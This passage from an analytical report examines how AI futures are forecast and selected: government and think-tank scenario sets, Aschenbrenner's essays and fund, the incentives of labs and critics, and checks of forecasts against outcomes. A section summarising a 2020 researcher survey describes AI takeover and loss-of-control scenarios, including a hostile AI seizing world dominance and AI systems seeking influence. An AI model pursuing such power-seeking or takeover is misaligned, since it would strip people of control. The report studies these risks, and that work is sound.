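The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, written for European decision-makers, also distinguishes its three projections only by how fast capabilities improve, but it gives more attention to adoption within them. It projects that adoption would become the main source of change if capabilities plateaued. Even in its fastest projection, institutions limit how quickly people can use new capabilities.

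According to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described three possible outcomes for the labour market in a speech to business economists in February 2026. AI uptake could be widespread but gradual enough to avoid mass joblessness, it could be fast enough to severely damage the job market, or it could stall.

| Set | Pace of capability gains | Role of adoption | Does adoption alone separate any two scenarios? |
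|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2026 | Two slowed, two continued, one takeoff | One of six uncertainties | No |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | One plateau, one steady, three fast | Removed as a result of other parameters | No |
| Foresight Institute, 2025 | Not the basis for choosing | Secondary to what people build | No |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | Stalled, slowed, continued, accelerated | A background influence | No |
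| appliedAI Institute | Plateau, continued, accelerated | Affects results within each projection | No |
| Barr, 2026 | Not the basis for choosing | Separates the three outcomes | Perhaps |

Barr's entry is only "perhaps" because uptake could stall for technical reasons, in which case capability would differ too.

Every set in the table that sorts by pace has at least one future where AI slows down or stalls, as the plot explanation predicts. Diffusion-led futures are still scarce, and plot can't explain why. The authors' jobs may explain more. A team that has to explain AI to policymakers begins with what AI can do, while a central banker begins with employment and prices. One speech is thin evidence for this, but it shows that an official can sort futures by use when that is what matters to his work.

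### What the number of scenarios means

A set with two slow scenarios and one fast one does not imply that slow progress is twice as likely. The appliedAI Institute is unusual in giving probabilities: 5% for a plateau, 50% for continued progress and 45% for acceleration.

The institute therefore believes acceleration is nine times as likely as a plateau, but it describes each once, which gives a selection ratio of 9 in favour of the slow future. Scenario sets can therefore exaggerate the chance of slow progress, just as single stories may exaggerate the chance of fast progress.

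For example, Open Frontier's predecessor had a capability score of 3. After AI advanced dramatically, the UK government lowered the score to 1 because it wanted the scenario to represent a slowdown. It did not suggest that a slowdown had become more likely.

Voting for "diverse and informative" futures also introduces bias. If six of the 13 remaining combinations had ended in similar takeoffs, a panel looking for diversity would probably have kept only one or two, even if most of its members expected a takeoff. A panel looking for informative futures may favour those that give officials a problem to solve. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, but "not because it is unlikely". It thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. So scenario builders can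 leave out an uneventful future even when they aren't trying to tell a dramatic story. Barnett and colleagues quote a 2006 remark by the scholar Cynthia Selin that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when their makers aim for objectivity.

Many of the same people also worked on these sets. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who gave comments to the Centre for Future Generations, which used AI 2027's estimates of computing power to help set its upper limits. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, contributed to the think tank's scenarios and advised on the British update. Because of this overlap, the sets that sort the future by capability are not independent judgements that capability matters most.

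Short horizons hide differences in adoption too. Suppose firms need 20 years to adapt fully to AI in one future and 40 years in another, and make steady progress in both. After four years they would be 20% and 10% adapted, so the two futures would look much alike in a scenario that ended in 2030. The British comparison with electrification has the same problem, since electrification's largest gains took decades to arrive. GO-Science does add a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario. In the outlook for Slow Burn, AI's economic effect could stay as modest as information technology's in the 1990s if the obstacles to adoption remain.

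Slow futures that depend on capability can also go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. In their scenario where progress stalls, AI in mid-2030 can complete about half of the software tasks that take a person four hours. But the UK government reports that by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out, METR had already measured a similar success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours. A slow future that depended on adoption would still be consistent with this result.

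### Readers who use only part of a set

The UK government says departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, but it gives no number of readers. Thirteen government bodies took part in workshops for the update. AI 2027's website reached a much larger audience, with almost one million visitors within weeks, though the two figures measure different things. An official who changes a national programme because of a scenario may matter more than thousands of casual readers.

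*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) is more critical of how governments use such work, arguing that existing predictions and scenarios stay underused because nobody turns them into a list of what the state must be able to do. In a first assessment, every crisis in the paper's library fitted at least two of the five British futures. Emergency planners may therefore learn more from working through one crisis in detail than from comparing scenarios of slow and fast AI progress.

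Even when a scenario set includes slow progress, its users can leave it out. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British set, it assumed that AI would become highly capable and asked how the health system would use it. It therefore kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows.

The department asked how deeply AI would enter the health system and whether the system would come to depend on particular suppliers. With capability settled, adoption could have become the main uncertainty, but all three starting scenarios score 4 or 5 on it. None describes a country with excellent medical AI that most of its hospitals have not yet managed to use.

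## Situational Awareness and the interests of authors, funders and audiences

Authors, investors and readers find some predictions about AI more useful than others, and some of these people have a lot of money at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner is the clearest case. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting superintelligence by the end of the decade. At the same time, he launched an investment fund that would profit if investors came to share his view.

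### The essays and their author

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, extends trends measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Better algorithms add roughly the same again:

*√10 × √10 = 10 times a year, or 10,000 times in four years*

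Aschenbrenner also counts the gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent. In his view, growth of this kind took AI from a preschooler's abilities to a clever high-school student's in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and another jump of that size would make AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In his scenario, hundreds of millions of AI systems doing AI research would then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. China would be trying to catch up, and the US government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

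Situational Awareness contains most of the plot of AI 2027 and came out ten months earlier, though Aschenbrenner wrote it as an argument, not a story. In its scenario, the pace of AI progress drives events, and slow institutions hardly delay them.

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19. He then worked for the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and in 2023 joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control superintelligence. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He says he only shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and was really fired for a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denies this, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025), a profile based on conversations with more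 than a dozen people who know him or his world.

There is no reliable count of the essays' readers, but Goldman reports that technology founders, investors and national security officials passed them around, and that Ivanka Trump praised them on social media. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized the 165 pages in ten takeaways within weeks. An expert on AI governance told Goldman that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories, and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was to package them well. If so, the essays succeeded more because of their presentation and timing than because of new information.

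### The fund

The fund is also called Situational Awareness. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in chipmakers, power companies and other businesses likely to gain from AI, and bet against industries that might fall behind. By October 2025, a year and a half after its founder lost his job, it managed more than $1.5 billion.

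The fund then grew very large, partly with borrowed money, and reported a return of 439% for the first half of 2026. In July, AI shares fell and its lenders demanded more collateral. The fund had to sell most of its public shares at a discount to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. According to The Decoder, Aschenbrenner was asking investors for new capital only days before the collapse. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* puts the fund's assets at $45 billion at the start of July and about $10 billion after the sale. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the *Financial Times*, gives the earlier figure as more than $20 billion. The higher number may include investments bought on credit.

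*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. An investor who put in $100 in January had about $539 by the end of June. By the end of September, that investor had about $189, while someone who put in $100 at the end of June had $35.

In November 2026 the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. It had started buying public shares again. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund's largest disclosed holding, the Australian company SharonAI, fell 58% in October, though the fund may have sold its shares before then. Aschenbrenner is considering raising more money in 2027.

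### Gain, bias and error

People who bring up Aschenbrenner's fund often treat three separate claims as one: that he gains from his forecast, that the gain shaped the forecast, and that the forecast is wrong.

Leopold Aschenbrenner plainly gains if more people come to believe in AGI. In a podcast interview around the launch of Situational Awareness, he said that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x". Investors would make that money as soon as other people believed in AGI, whether or not anyone built it.

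It is much harder to show that the gain shaped the forecast. A former OpenAI employee told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed the essays' themes at a company meeting, so he apparently held these views before he had a fund. But he was working for an AI company at the time, and some former colleagues suspect that he was already preparing for what he did next. A spokesperson says Aschenbrenner keeps almost all of his own money in the fund, which suggests that he believes what he tells investors. In his letter of 24 November, written after the 65% loss, he still predicts superintelligence in 2028. He may be convinced of it, or he may find it hard to drop the forecast in a letter to clients when his whole fund depends on it.

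Even if the gain did shape the forecast, it wouldn't follow that the forecast is wrong. Suppose a reader gives fast progress a 30% chance. An independent expert would predict fast progress 80% of the time if it were really coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. When this expert predicts it, the reader should move to 63%:

*(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63*

Now suppose the expert owns shares in AI companies, and would predict fast progress 95% of the time if it were coming and 80% of the time if it weren't. The same prediction should raise the reader's estimate of the chance of fast progress only to 34%. These numbers are invented, but in such cases the reader learns less from a biased forecast and ends up roughly where they started. A reader who concludes that progress will be slow because a fund manager predicts fast progress has overcorrected for the bias.

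The fund's returns are also a poor test of the forecast. The Decoder argues that Aschenbrenner's view of AI could be correct even though his timing and borrowing were not. Some banks had offered to lend him four to five times the fund's capital. A fund that has $100 of its own and borrows $400 can buy $500 of shares, and if they fall by 15% it loses $75, or three quarters of its money. Its lenders may then force it to sell, so it misses any recovery. Borrowing also magnifies gains, so the 439% return did not prove that he was right.

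### Money and reputation on every side

AI laboratories have the most money at stake. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as making their own version of Aschenbrenner's bet, in which the belief that AGI is near is worth billions. Anthropic is seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in its planned share listing. If, for illustration, investors see a 10% chance that such a company will be worth $10 trillion and otherwise expect it to be worth $400 billion, they should value it at $1.36 trillion. If they raised their estimate of that chance by only five percentage points, to 15%, the value would rise by nearly half a trillion dollars, to $1.84 trillion.

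A motive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, but laboratories have sometimes interfered with the evidence on AI progress. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's results. The version of a model that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Much of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research also comes from laboratory staff, who have reasons to play up its contribution.

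Many people are just as suspicious of warnings from laboratories. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) calls AI companies flawed messengers on the dangers of AI because critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking regulation that suits them. Newton, a journalist, discloses at the start of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Organisations that work on AI safety depend largely on donors, who have more reason to give if the danger is close. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, donated hundreds of millions of dollars to causes that included research on AI governance. But not everyone in the field welcomes a story of fast progress that helps their cause. Several told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had turned arguments for caution into a sales pitch, and one former OpenAI researcher said that some of them "basically think he sold out".

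Sceptics have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor's planned book would sell badly if superintelligence arrived first, and Gary Marcus would lose some of his standing as a critic. An academic may care about reputation as much as an engineer cares about shares. People can also make money from pessimism. Citrini sells research to investors, and Aschenbrenner blamed part of his July losses on short sellers, who profit when shares fall. These sums are probably far smaller than what the laboratories have at stake, though nobody seems to have added them up.

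Opposed interests can still produce similar futures. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts written more or less as manifestos:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and wants countries to agree on an "off switch".
- The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to solve every material problem and treats regulation as an obstacle.
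- The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) concentrates on present injustice and wants communities to be free to refuse harmful systems.

Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future each text describes, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much choice people still have. They argue that all three outlooks treat AI's course as largely fixed, which narrows the policies that governments consider. This doesn't fit well with their own finding that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject. They also picked only one text for each outlook.

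MIRI and Andreessen want opposite policies, and only Andreessen makes his living from investments, yet both write about a future in which nearly everything depends on AI's power. A financial stake in AI companies can't explain why both do. DAIR doesn't write about slow adoption either, since its concern is harm that AI is already doing.

### Who joins a laboratory

People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have a strong reason to work on it or write about it, while those who expect it to matter about as much as the spreadsheet will probably choose other careers. AI laboratories could therefore fill up with people who expect fast progress, even if nobody changed their mind after joining.

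In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, gives further figures.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
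| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Median economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so nobody forecast them directly. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, and they linked AI doing more of their own work to higher unemployment in much the same way. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public don't seem to have different theories of the labour market, and attribute the gap to different experience of what AI can do.

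Experience is a plausible cause, but a survey taken at one moment can't separate it from the others. The selection formula from the start of this report shows how strong self-selection would have to be to explain the whole gap. The odds of expecting a Nobel-level discovery are 39 to 61 among the public and 91 to 9 among staff:

*(91 ÷ 9) ÷ (39 ÷ 61) ≈ 16*

People who expect such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to end up at Anthropic. But the company doesn't hire from the public at random. If 70% of the engineers and researchers it might hire already expected the discovery, they would only have to be a little over 4 times as likely as the rest to end up there. Staff may also have come to expect it because of their colleagues or the value of their shares. To find out, someone would have to question applicants before the company hired or rejected them, then question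 both groups again a few years later.

### What audiences reward

Readers and editors also choose whom to listen to. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Experts who were in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. He also found that people who explained most events with one big idea generally forecast worse than those who drew on many, but a single big idea is easier to present on television.

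This is a correlation, and fame may have caused some experts' overconfidence rather than resulted from it. The questions covered topics such as elections, wars and economic growth, so the result can't show how well anyone forecasts AI. Aschenbrenner has one big idea and is famous for it, but the same could be said of some well-known sceptics, so the result doesn't favour forecasts of slow progress either.

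Experiments on headlines give firmer evidence about audiences. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) uses records from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The data covered about 105,000 versions of stories, with 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it.

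The 2.3% increase is relative to a click rate of about 1.5%, so one more negative word would bring roughly 35 extra clicks for every 100,000 views. An editor can get a gain like this by changing only the headline. NDTV took its report on Aschenbrenner's fund from a syndicated feed and edited only the headline, which begins with his nickname, "Nostradamus".

However, negative stories about AI aren't necessarily about fast progress. Gradual disempowerment is slow and ends terribly, while Andreessen's cheerful future arrives fast. Robertson and colleagues found that words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, while sad words increased them. Upworthy's visitors were also only choosing which short article to open, a much smaller decision than whether to believe a 165-page argument. A relevant experiment would give the same article on AI several equally gloomy headlines that differed only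 in how soon the change would come.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast from someone with a stake in the outcome can also help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts bring AI companies money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies began to use it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that failed to keep pace would fall behind its competitors.

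Aschenbrenner's essays could work similarly. If American officials act on his advice to race, Chinese officials have more reason to race too. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, told Goldman that people who want to speed up AI at all costs will use the essays even if Aschenbrenner doesn't share that aim. The fund's direct effect is less certain. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible, argued that a fund this size meaningfully provides capital. But most of its early purchases were of existing shares, so the money went to the previous owners rather than the companies. Higher share prices still make it easier for companies to raise money later. In July 2026 the effect reversed when the fund's forced sales pushed down technology shares around the world.

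A forecaster's record is harder to interpret when the forecast can affect the outcome. If someone predicts huge spending on data centres, persuades investors to pay for them, and the data centres are built, the forecast was accurate partly because the forecaster helped make it come true. A forecast of slow progress could come true in the same way if the forecaster persuaded governments to regulate or investors to stay away.

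Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that outsiders look for flaws in influential forecasting models. The physicist who checked AI 2027's timeline model did roughly that, but as a volunteer. Sarma and colleagues want universities, governments, charities and international partnerships to support such work permanently. RAND has an interest here, since the review names it among the organisations that already do part of this work and recommends more funding for it. Independence from the laboratories also seems hard to achieve even for people who recommend it, since language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's first draft, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it.

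### What insiders know and what some gave up

The best reply to this suspicion is that insiders know more, because they try models before the public does and hear about research results and spending plans early. On this view, the gap in Anthropic's survey partly reflects their better information, and readers who discount everyone with a stake in AI will discount many of the people best placed to predict how it will develop.

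The reply is stronger for some predictions than for others, because inside knowledge supports forecasts of capability much better than forecasts of diffusion. A researcher at a laboratory may know months before everyone else that a model can read medical scans, but has no special knowledge of when hospitals will change their procedures or how a court will rule on liability. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essays' dated predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, as one would expect if insiders' advantage is limited to what they work on. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to rely on secrets in any case, and writes that the essays draw on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

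Some people who predict fast progress have also made personal sacrifices to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He expected to lose shares that, by his own account, made up about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic. Newton reports that the post got 159 million views and put the risk of human extinction at the center of public debate.

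Such decisions are good evidence against the claim that money shaped these people's views. They are weaker evidence that the views are correct, because people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, and colleagues who talk every day can share the same mistake. Selection also affects which resignations become known. A researcher who quit because she thought AI would change little for decades would have no warning to give, and probably very few people would hear that she had left.

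## What forecasters expected and what has happened

Surveys can reach experts who haven't published a scenario or publicly resigned. Their answers help show whether experts expect fast progress as often as well-known stories depict it. The dates in some older forecasts have also passed, so it is now possible to check whether the people who expected fast progress were right.

### What experts expected for 2030

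The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. It regularly questions 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. It also questions members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Narayanan and Tetlock, reports the first three rounds.

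One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. On average, the experts expected that in 2030, 23% of the panel would choose the rapid description as the closest match to what had happened and 28% would choose the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

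These figures are forecasts of a vote, but the institute first reported them as the chances of each future. It corrected its report after critics objected, according to an update to Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Two panellists can both answer 23% for rapid progress and still disagree about how likely it is. One may be sure that 2030 will look ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid. Another may see a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will agree on it, and otherwise expect no votes for "rapid". The average vote each expects is 23%, but only the second panellist thinks there is a real chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

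Critics also complained that the slow future still includes substantial progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panellists who expected much less had no separate option to choose. One of the researchers replied that the "best match" also covers anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow future had already arrived. Either way, the 28% does not measure how many experts expected AI to stall.

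With these reservations, the experts' answers can be roughly compared with what gets published. The experts put the odds of rapid against slow progress at 23 to 28, or about 0.8, so they thought rapid progress slightly less likely than slow. Nobody has counted the published stories, but if readers came across eight fast stories for every slow one, the selection ratio would be about 10 (8 divided by 0.8).

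The three descriptions cover only what AI can do, and panellists were told to ignore how widely people use it. In answer to separate questions about adoption, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US working hours, up from about 4% in late 2024, and that self-driving cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. That would be fast growth, but more than four fifths of working hours would still not involve AI. The panel had seen an earlier estimate of 2% as the starting point, so its members may have thought they were forecasting a ninefold increase.

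By spring 2026, expectations had risen a little. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round in April and May in which panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

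In the same round, experts forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI was defined as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 25% chance to 2039 or earlier. AI 2027 forecasts comparable systems much sooner, so its famous scenario is faster than most of these experts expect.

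### How researchers divided up the ways AI could go wrong

An older survey allows a more direct comparison between belief and fiction, because its options included both a sudden takeover and a slow loss of control. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 replies. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category:

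- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems seek influence and eventually fail together, as in Christiano's "bang".
- AI pursues goals that are easy to measure until people lose influence, as in his "whimper".
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the average was between 15% and 18%. As a group, the researchers therefore thought the whimper about as likely as the sudden takeover. Clarke and colleagues remark that the takeover scenario had still received far more scrutiny than the others. If writers shared these researchers' views, any excess of takeover stories in print must have come from selection.

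The writers may have formed their views earlier, though. In the survey, 69% of respondents had become less convinced of the takeover scenario since their first year in the field. Stories could have matched what researchers believed when the genre took shape, then stayed the same as researchers' opinions changed.

"Other" received the highest median, 20%. Some researchers described the futures they had in mind, and most of these had no public write-up. This suggests that someone reading published scenarios in 2020 would have missed a good part of what specialists were worried about. The 20% may cover many unlikely futures, though, so it isn't evidence that published scenarios overlooked one especially likely future.

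The respondents reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. One reader pointed out that the survey's definition of an AI catastrophe seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. The researchers accepted the criticism but doubted that the flaw had changed the answers much.

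### Capability forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that were settled first. Four of those were about AI's performance on tests, and each time AI did better than most participants had thought likely.

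| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

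A good forecaster who gives many things a 2.3% chance will sometimes see one happen, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to dismiss. If the tests were unrelated, the chance of all four results, by the superforecasters' estimates, would be about 3 in 100,000. However, the same advances in language models drove much of the progress, so the four misses were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

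Later panels had more warning but still underestimated progress. In late 2025, LEAP asked experts about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so two extra problems account for much of the apparent leap.

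The spring 2026 round produced a similar result on a more robust measure, METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

LEAP's most ambitious mathematical question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven famous problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP asked. LEAP's *Wave 2* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) put the question to 277 experts in August and September 2025. Their median answer was a 60% chance, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI proved the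 Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

The solution is consistent with the experts' 60% forecast, but its timing is more surprising. If they had assumed the same chance of a solution in every month until the end of 2040, they would have given about 7% to a solution within 14 months. They probably expected AI to improve over that period, which would make an early solution even less likely. The proof is also hard to reconcile with the prediction that AI would not discover new science independently by early 2029, which both the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor signed in November 2025. A defender of that prediction could still dispute whether the AI worked independently.

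Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events also looks doubtful. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had argued that in forecasting, unlike in chess, extra computation gives a machine no decisive advantage. The prediction especially concerned teams of people using simple tools, so it may still hold, but the margin looks small.

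### Kokotajlo's record

These results would favour fast stories more clearly if the stories' own predictions had been more accurate. Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" is the best early example of such a story. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and wrote it one year at a time, as his team later wrote AI 2027.

An outside reader graded its predictions in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

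| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

More than half of Kokotajlo's predictions were entirely correct, and errors increased for dates further ahead. The grader spent about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. A stricter judge might give lower marks, but probably not low enough to make the record poor.

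Most of the best predictions concerned the technology. Kokotajlo expected companies to stop relying on ever larger models and instead let models work for longer, write notes to themselves and check one another's output. That is roughly how chatbots became reasoning models and then agents. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he was partly lucky with the exact years.

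Kokotajlo's predictions about society were much weaker. He expected AI-made propaganda and censorship to split the internet until liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He now says he basically got this wrong, though he isn't sure how much covert influence there is. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but they did not.

The essay's fame also reflects a selection effect. Journalists interview someone whose 2021 forecast came true, and few people remember the forecasts that failed. If 100 people had each published a scenario with a 3% chance of looking this good, the chance of at least one success would have been 95%. But long scenarios with specific dates were rare in 2021, so luck among many competitors is a weaker explanation here than it would be for a successful stock-market forecaster.

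There has been less time to test AI 2027's predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's events would take about 18 months. A note added later raised the estimate to about 75%, using data up to July 2026.

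The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. When each prediction counted equally, the February average was already 75%. The graders preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate, which lowered the figure to between 58% and 66%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

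In the scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months, until August 2027. Lifland and colleagues forecast later dates. Assuming that companies go as fast as is technically possible, their separate medians for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers are November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

Much of the technical progress in AI 2027 has happened so far, but the biggest misses included parts that made it a good story, such as a clear protagonist and a rival state fully committed to the race. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the AI Futures Project estimated the real American lead at zero to two months. The scenario also predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in a national project by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't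 happened, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Aschenbrenner's essays have a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade, and this error matters for his argument that the US could keep its lead.

AI 2027 overestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, but the superforecasters and many experts underestimated it, some of them by a much wider margin. This supports the idea that fast-progress stories succeed partly because they are closer to the truth. Even readers who don't care for thrillers have good reason in 2026 to take Kokotajlo more seriously than someone who dismissed the whole subject in 2021.

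The forecasting record is weaker support for the rest of the fast-progress story, because people who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree completely about what follows from them. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100.

The record of what AI can do does not test the argument that its adoption will be slow. A mathematical proof needs no insurer or operating licence, and software can often check it. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a hospital would still face the same questions about liability when using AI.

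### Forecasts about use, money and public reaction

Few forecasts about adoption have been settled, and most of those that have concern sales or public attention. The largest set comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of the survey's 421 participants, many of whom were early in their careers. The participants leaned strongly towards fast progress, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

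| Forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest participants, on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027, on the leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
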